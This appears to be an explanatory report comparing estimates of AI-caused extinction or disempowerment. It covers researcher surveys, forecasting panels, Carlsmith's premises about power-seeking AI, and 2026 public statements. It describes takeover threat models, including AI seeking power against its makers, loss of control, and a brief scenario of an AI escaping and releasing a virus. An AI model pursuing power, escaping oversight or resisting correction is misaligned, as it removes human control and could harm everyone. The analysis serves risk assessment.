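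Observers disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The remark about life-critical cases is consistent with the denial, because it can refer to particular tasks. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. The passage describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That is close to governing, though the essay presents it as one possible future rather than a recommendation. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times'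 *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

In public, Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society to AI, yet they lead efforts to build systems that could make doing so tempting. Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. He says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes having aligned AI systems monitor the others and stay ahead of them, but he too thinks people will lose control on the present path.

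Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also hard to apply. Drafting a national budget is a task, but whoever drafts it is governing if no minister can judge the draft and rejecting it would close the hospitals. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

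Even so, a bad handover that people could reverse would be very different from extinction, because they could learn from it and choose again. If they could not reverse it, the machines would have to meet Alexander's condition of full alignment on the first attempt, and current tests cannot show that they do.

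## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Surveys show how likely various informed people think it is that machines will replace humanity, but not whether that would be a loss. The median AI researcher gives about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Forecasters with strong records on short-term questions have put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%, while a group of people who work on existential risk gave 25% for extinction or disempowerment. These estimates differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

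### What 2,778 AI researchers answered

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. About 15% of them, or 2,778, took it. The results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. Grace's group surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by mid-2026, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon".

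Each respondent randomly got one of three questions about extinction. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The hundred-year question was the general question limited to the next hundred years.

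The median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The loss-of-control question had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and the hundred-year question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, so the 5% median does not represent a consensus among AI researchers.

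The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers don't show that half of the respondents see at least a 5% chance of everyone dying. AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction makes up a fairly small share of the total, because some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

In a broader question put to everyone, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome 5% or more. The median for the worst outcome has been 5% in every published survey since 2016. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although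 OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys and public worry about AI had grown.

Other answers give a more mixed picture of how worried researchers are. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Asked about eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, the median respondent considered only one, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. And 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 47% for automation leaving most people economically powerless, the listed scenario closest to gradual displacement.

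### What they thought about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to judge the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance", meaning 41–60%, of being broadly correct.

Respondents were more cautious about what would happen soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The answers fit the view that machines will probably surpass people by a wide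 margin, but they show much less agreement that this will happen abruptly. They date from 2023, well before AI led any sizeable share of research at the companies that build it.

### How much the wording matters

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the loss-of-control question got the higher median. The difference in answers was small, with 51% of those who got the loss-of-control question saying 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general question. Because many people answer such questions in round numbers, that was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

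Question format seems to matter more. "Extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents rating it had to assume that HLMI would exist. Both should push the answers up, but the mean was only 9%, well below the means for all three extinction questions. This is probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them think about the good ones as well. AI Impacts calls the 5% median robust because it barely changes between questions, but three of the four questions share most of their wording, so they are not a very demanding test.

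Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI, which covers every task, but not until 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Researchers who named the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years implied 34 years. If such small changes can move a date by decades, the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% one deserves little weight.

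Grace and colleagues describe the most extreme case, which comes from a separate study of college graduates. Some of the graduates first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

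AI Impacts replies that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent and would have no reason to enter 5. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though more thought should have exposed the mistake. This is a good answer for respondents who had an estimate before they saw the question, but a weaker one for those who made one up on the spot, and there were probably many of them.

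### Who answers

In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but only 15% of the researchers invited took part, which leaves a lot of room for bias. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given a chance that high, to about 94%, if all of them would have. Trusting the 58% figure therefore requires other evidence about who took part.

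The evidence about who responded is fairly reassuring. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50. About 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. People who study AI safety probably did respond more often than others, but only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall figure.

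The strongest evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median by flooding the survey is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median. But "very little" describes someone who can't remember thinking about the subject, which suggests that 5% is a first reaction for many respondents.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could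 support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of particular risks and how to address them. One researcher who took part later regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

The question with five outcomes assumes that HLMI will arrive, but the three extinction questions do not. They ask about "future AI advances", so respondents could answer them while believing that HLMI will never arrive. The median answers to these three questions were as high or higher, so the assumption does not explain the 5%. The loss-of-control question names a mechanism, though a vague one, and people who got it gave slightly higher answers than people who got the general question.

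AI Impacts argues more broadly that such guesses are worth collecting. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Governments also have to decide how strictly to regulate AI, and any decision depends on somebody's guess about the risks, written down or not. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are not very reliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

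This is a better defence of the survey than of some uses of it. The results are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a small group of campaigners. But Dietterich is right that they contain very little analysis of how likely extinction is, because a respondent who spends a minute on the question has no time to analyse it.

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report a survey they ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They chose to ask "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than ask for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers, or about 125, concerned existential risk, while 4.0% concerned alignment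 and control and 1.0% concerned disempowerment. Because an answer could fall into several categories, these three categories together cover at most 8.4% of the answers.

This is consistent with a 5% median. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending human control and is nearly certain to flood elections with fake videos, and name the videos as the bigger worry. If every researcher thought that way, the median for extinction would be 5% and the share who named it first would be zero. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* makes a similar point, that the value of the survey answers lay in what they revealed about present concerns, "not in their predictive power".

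The two results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of everyone dying means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who believed the 5% and ranked risks by expected deaths would probably put extinction first. Most people don't rank their worries that way, and many respondents to the 2023 survey had disempowerment in mind. But the London result suggests that few researchers hold the 5% as a firm belief that shapes what they care about.

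O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It shows that extinction is more prominent in public debate than among researchers' own worries, but not that the risk is small, since nobody in the survey estimated it. They also complain that forecasting questions hide the diversity of opinion among researchers. That is a fair criticism of headlines that report only a median, but a set of answers running from 0% to 70% makes most of that diversity visible.

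The London survey is larger than the one by Grace and colleagues, but a smaller share of the people invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors of online research papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the analysis covers the 4,260 of them who had also ticked a consent box. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of those invited answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, and they accept that people who find such questions interesting were probably more likely to answer.

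Their sample was also broader, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

More recent evidence suggests that researchers have become more worried about the pace of AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys had different questions and different respondents,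 so the difference between their results does not measure a trend. Researchers could also favour a slowdown while holding almost any estimate of the risk of extinction.

### Forecasters in a tournament

AI researchers know about AI but have no particular skill at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore brought them together with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions on short-term questions. It included 88 superforecasters and 74 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological dangers or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

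As Grace and colleagues report, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. AI experts gave 3%, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. That test is much stricter than the researcher survey's wording, which might also cover a comfortable life under permanent machine rule.

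Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differed by a factor of eight even though both groups answered the same question, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in definition. Months of discussion did little to close it. The factor of eight is very rough, because the expert groups were small and the margin of error for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%. It is also unclear whether skill at short-term questions carries over to one about the year 2100.

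The same people also forecast a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Both groups considered such a catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction.

### A catastrophe in a fast world and a slow one

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest large set of forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

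The forecasts were conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. These figures rose to 1% and 5% by 2050, and to 2% and 10% by 2100.

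These forecasts include disasters far short of extinction. One that just met the threshold today would kill some 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. If the ratios from the 2022 tournament still held, the experts' 10% would imply roughly a 2% or 3% chance of extinction, though no one on the panel gave that estimate and the ratios may have changed. The panel's question also excludes cases in which machines permanently disempower humanity without killing anyone.

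The 10% figure assumes the rapid scenario, so it isn't the experts' overall estimate. Combining it with the 2% figure for the slow scenario gives 6% if the two scenarios are equally likely, or 3.6% if the rapid one has a 20% chance. As of December 2026, the slow scenario looks doubtful because AI leads a good part of the research at one AI company, but the rapid scenario still requires an enormous advance in robotics within four years.

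In their written comments, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws first.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public only 35%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm, though in the 2022 tournament they doubted that it would cause human extinction.

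The Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some experts chose a high share because they expect AI to play a part in nearly every future war or epidemic. A war that generals fight with AI advice could then count as an AI catastrophe, even if the AI followed its instructions.

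### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

Some researchers study whether a risk is too high to accept. In June 2026 a team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland reported the results of a survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give their views anonymously over several rounds. The University of Queensland (2026) says the survey had three rounds and that anonymity limited the influence of individual interests. According to MIT Sloan, the experts placed catastrophic risks from AI "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

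An expert could share the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction and still consistently call the risk intolerable, because safety standards for accidents that could kill very large numbers of people allow only tiny probabilities. For an airliner, a 1% chance of crashing on each flight would be far above any tolerable threshold, even though the plane would land safely 99 times out of 100.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a similar judgement from American national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The result is notable mainly because many of them spent their careers weighing risks against the danger of falling behind a rival. The Future of Life Institute,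 which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

### People who work on the danger

The highest median comes from people who work on this risk professionally. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine answered 70% or more, and none answered less than 5%, the median among AI researchers in general.

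Self-selection is much stronger here than in the surveys of researchers. Few people build a career around a danger they consider negligible, and those people are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. The organisers say the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. The respondents could still be right, since specialists in a danger, such as volcanologists, often know more about it than other people do as well as worrying more. But the number isn't independent evidence for the arguments that persuaded the respondents to enter the field.

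The question also does not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and anything else that could end human control. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and expected it mostly from the after-effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, so two of them could expect the same future and give very different answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values.

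A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why they disagree. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

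One explanation is that people become worried once they understand the arguments. The survey's conclusion leans towards this view, recommending clearer teaching of the basic concepts. But scepticism could just as well explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find the subject silly won't read about it. Theologians know more arguments for the existence of God than atheists do, on average, but that doesn't prove God exists. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and see whether their estimates rose. Someone can also understand that a machine can't finish its task once it is switched off, yet not know the technical name for this idea.

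### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. In 88% of the answers, the model gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher numbers. A typical cheap model gave about 7%, and a typical expensive one gave 13%.

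Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls, and developers' choices during alignment. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. If so, counting the models as 241 more experts would count some of the human answers twice. Agreement among the models is no better as evidence, because it could come from shared sources, like agreement among newspapers that copy one news agency. The models do not seem to have copied one number exactly, though, since researchers' answers to the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

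The pattern with price may arise only because more capable models have absorbed more of what worried people have written, so it doesn't show that their estimates are more accurate. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does, the result is mainly useful as a warning to people who ask a chatbot about the risk, because its consistent answers hide how much human experts disagree.

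### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results with the outcome that each group considered. Only the two tournament rows are about extinction alone.

| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers (same survey) | October 2023 | The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
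| 655 AI researchers (same survey) | October 2023 | AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2,704 AI researchers (same survey) | October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | 9% |
| 88 superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | – |
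| Expert panel (same wave) | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 10% | – |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 241 language models (Kauk) | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 10.2% |
| 3,718 written answers from AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Greatest single worry about AI | No probability; 3.4% named existential risk | – |

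## How individual estimates are built and why they differ

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at their probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained his in a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided this scenario into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. In *Superforecasting the premises*, he later compared his figures with those of a group of superforecasters.

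| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
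| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thought similar disasters that do not fit all six premises would add a percentage point or two. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His estimate was about 1% with low-end inputs and about 40% with high-end inputs. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

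### Changing two premises

Suppose two readers accept four of Carlsmith's figures and disagree only about premises 3 and 5, on how hard safe systems are to build and whether the damage would grow into a general loss of power. If one reader puts both premises at 10% and the other puts both at 97%, their totals are 0.3% and 30%. These differ by a factor of more than 90, even though the readers agree about when the machines will arrive and why companies will build them.

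The superforecasters, for example, thought safe systems would be harder to build than Carlsmith did, but they doubted that the damage would spread. They were also much less sure that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question about values. Without that premise (premise 6), the ratio between the two products falls from about 25 to about 10.

New evidence can also change the total estimate without changing the probabilities of the disputed premises. Someone who thinks the events of 2026 have more or less confirmed premises 1 and 2 can set both to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's product to about 10%. But if the machines arrive decades earlier than expected, people have less time to learn how to make them safe, so the probability of premise 3 should probably rise too.

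### Whether multiplying understates the risk

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. To estimate premise 5, a forecaster has to imagine a world where companies have deployed systems they cannot control and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world the tests have failed and governments have been slow, so a complete loss of control is more likely than it seems today. Without this conditioning, three premises at 40% each multiply to 6.4%, but if all three were true in the same 40% of possible futures, the right answer would be 40%.

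People may also be reluctant to write down very high probabilities. If six steps each have a 99% chance, the chance of all six is 94%, but a cautious forecaster who enters 90% for each gets 53%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". The superforecasters' answers fit this pattern, since their six figures multiply to 0.2% but they gave 1% when asked about the whole argument. That does not show which answer was better, and a group's figures may not multiply to its overall estimate even if each member's do.

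The opposite mistake is to overlook how many steps a vivid story has. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher figure, although a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. A story in which an AI escapes, hides, hires a laboratory and releases a lethal virus can similarly feel like one event. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have about a 6% chance.

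Carlsmith's defence of multiplying the probabilities of several premises is roughly that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to happen. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A stronger reason to think his method gives too low a total is that there is more than one route to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two of them:

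p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. In the first route the AI is badly aligned (p₃). In the second it is well aligned, but people cannot correct it (p₄). With p₁ at 80%, p₂ at 50%, and p₃ and p₄ at 20%, the first route contributes 8% and the second 6.4%, so an estimate that includes only the first misses nearly half of the 14.4% total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise argues that a total can leave out gradual displacement only if its probability is zero. If the chance of takeover were 5% and the chance of permanent displacement without a takeover were 3%, the total would be nearly 8%.

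*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* objects that Carlsmith's method starts from how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If reaching it takes five separate successes, each with a 90% chance, people have a 41% chance of failing. Multiplying makes the risk look large here because safety, rather than catastrophe, requires many steps.

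A forecaster's estimate depends partly on which outcome they treat as normal. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no disaster, "an awful lot of confidence". That is a lot if disaster will happen unless people prevent it, but not if disaster requires an unusual chain of events. For example, it isn't overconfident to be 95% sure that your house will not burn down this year. The best check available is probably to estimate the risk from both starting points and explain the difference.

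### The statements of autumn 2026

Most of the public estimates from September and October 2026 are much less explicit than Carlsmith's. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted many of them, but Coxon did not give a probability when warning of the danger. According to Zeteo, Coxon told CNN that the frightening prospect was AI making itself more intelligent, not what the models could do now.

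Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but saw several ways for AI to go badly.

In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called the numbers subjective. He thought most people could die if that happened, which is not a forecast that everyone would.

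In November, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) treats this as an estimate of 10%. But measured by ratios, even 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so it is unclear how far his estimate had risen. He sounded more alarmed, and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers rushed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If people then had an even chance of losing control of it, the risk would be about 17%, which fits his statement about rushing ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November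 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster at full speed, but that is a paraphrase with no clear time span.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave the highest estimate in this group. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He expected people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He did not claim precision and explained that several fundamental debates remain unresolved. Unresolved debates alone do not imply a figure of 50%. With three independent debates, each equally likely to go well or badly, the chance of disaster would be 12.5% if all three had to go badly and 87.5% if one were enough.

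Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", but didn't name a date. He said this in a video testimonial described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Alex Turner, who proved the best-known theorem about power-seeking and later left Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive judgement. In September he had given the same figure for takeover, with no date. Both figures can be exactly right only if nearly every takeover kills everyone, and does so within ten years. "One in three" is more likely a rough expression of how worried he is.

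### Low estimates and refusals to estimate

LeCun's estimate is below 1%, according to a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Such estimates are usually called "P(doom)". Grey and Segerie point out that this can mean the probability of extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate it.

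Newer sceptics tend to criticise the forecasts without offering their own estimates. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible". Klainerman sees no sign of AI that can keep improving itself without people, and doubts that training can produce new concepts on the level of calculus or evolution. These are reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument much less, because Premise 1 requires only that AI beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, such as hacking or military strategy. Klainerman also expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks.

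Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replied to Hubinger that such probabilities aren't based on any data, model or observations. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold is right that "10%" from a senior scientist sounds like a measurement but isn't one. But Gold also calls the risks of AI "serious", which could mean one in a thousand or one in two, while a number at least lets people see how much they disagree.

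The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who declined to pick a position, describes the debate in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) as layers of arguments, rejoinders and rejoinders to those. He admits that until recently he knew only the first layer. A person's estimate may depend on which layer they reached last, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The people someone talks to also influence their estimate. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it, and that he could not fully correct for their influence.

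One person can also give more than one estimate. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in 20 years. It also quotes him as saying he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%.

### A common yearly rate

A chance p over n years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For example, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. The table uses this conversion wherever the forecaster gave a time span.

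| Forecaster | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Estimate | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None | No figure | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None | Above 10% | Above 1% |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None | 1 in 3 | 4% |
| Hinton, quoted by MIRI | AI kills everyone | 20 years | None | 10% | 0.5% |
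| Irving, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | None | None | About 50% | – |
| Nanda, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | None | None | At least 10% | – |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | AI kills everyone | None | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Near certainty | – |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% | 5.3% |
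| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% | The same |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | Developers rush ahead without precautions | Well above 10% | The same |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | 5% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Above 10% | Above 0.2% |
| LeCun, 2023 | "Doom", undefined | None | None | Below 1% | – |

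The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% within a hundred years works out to about 0.05% a year. Turner's estimate of one in three is about seven times as high in total and nearly 80 times as high per year, because it covers a shorter period. The gap is this large even though Turner's estimate covers only extinction and the researchers' also covers disempowerment.

The annual rates are only for comparison, because hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year. Christiano's September figures imply a higher risk in the second and third years than in the first. A constant 4% a year would give humanity a 98% chance of dying out within a century, which Turner did not predict. A researcher who gives 5% for the century might expect all of the danger to fall in the next ten years. The rate for that decade would then be 0.5% a year, about half of Hubinger's minimum instead of a twentieth.

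### What an extreme estimate would require

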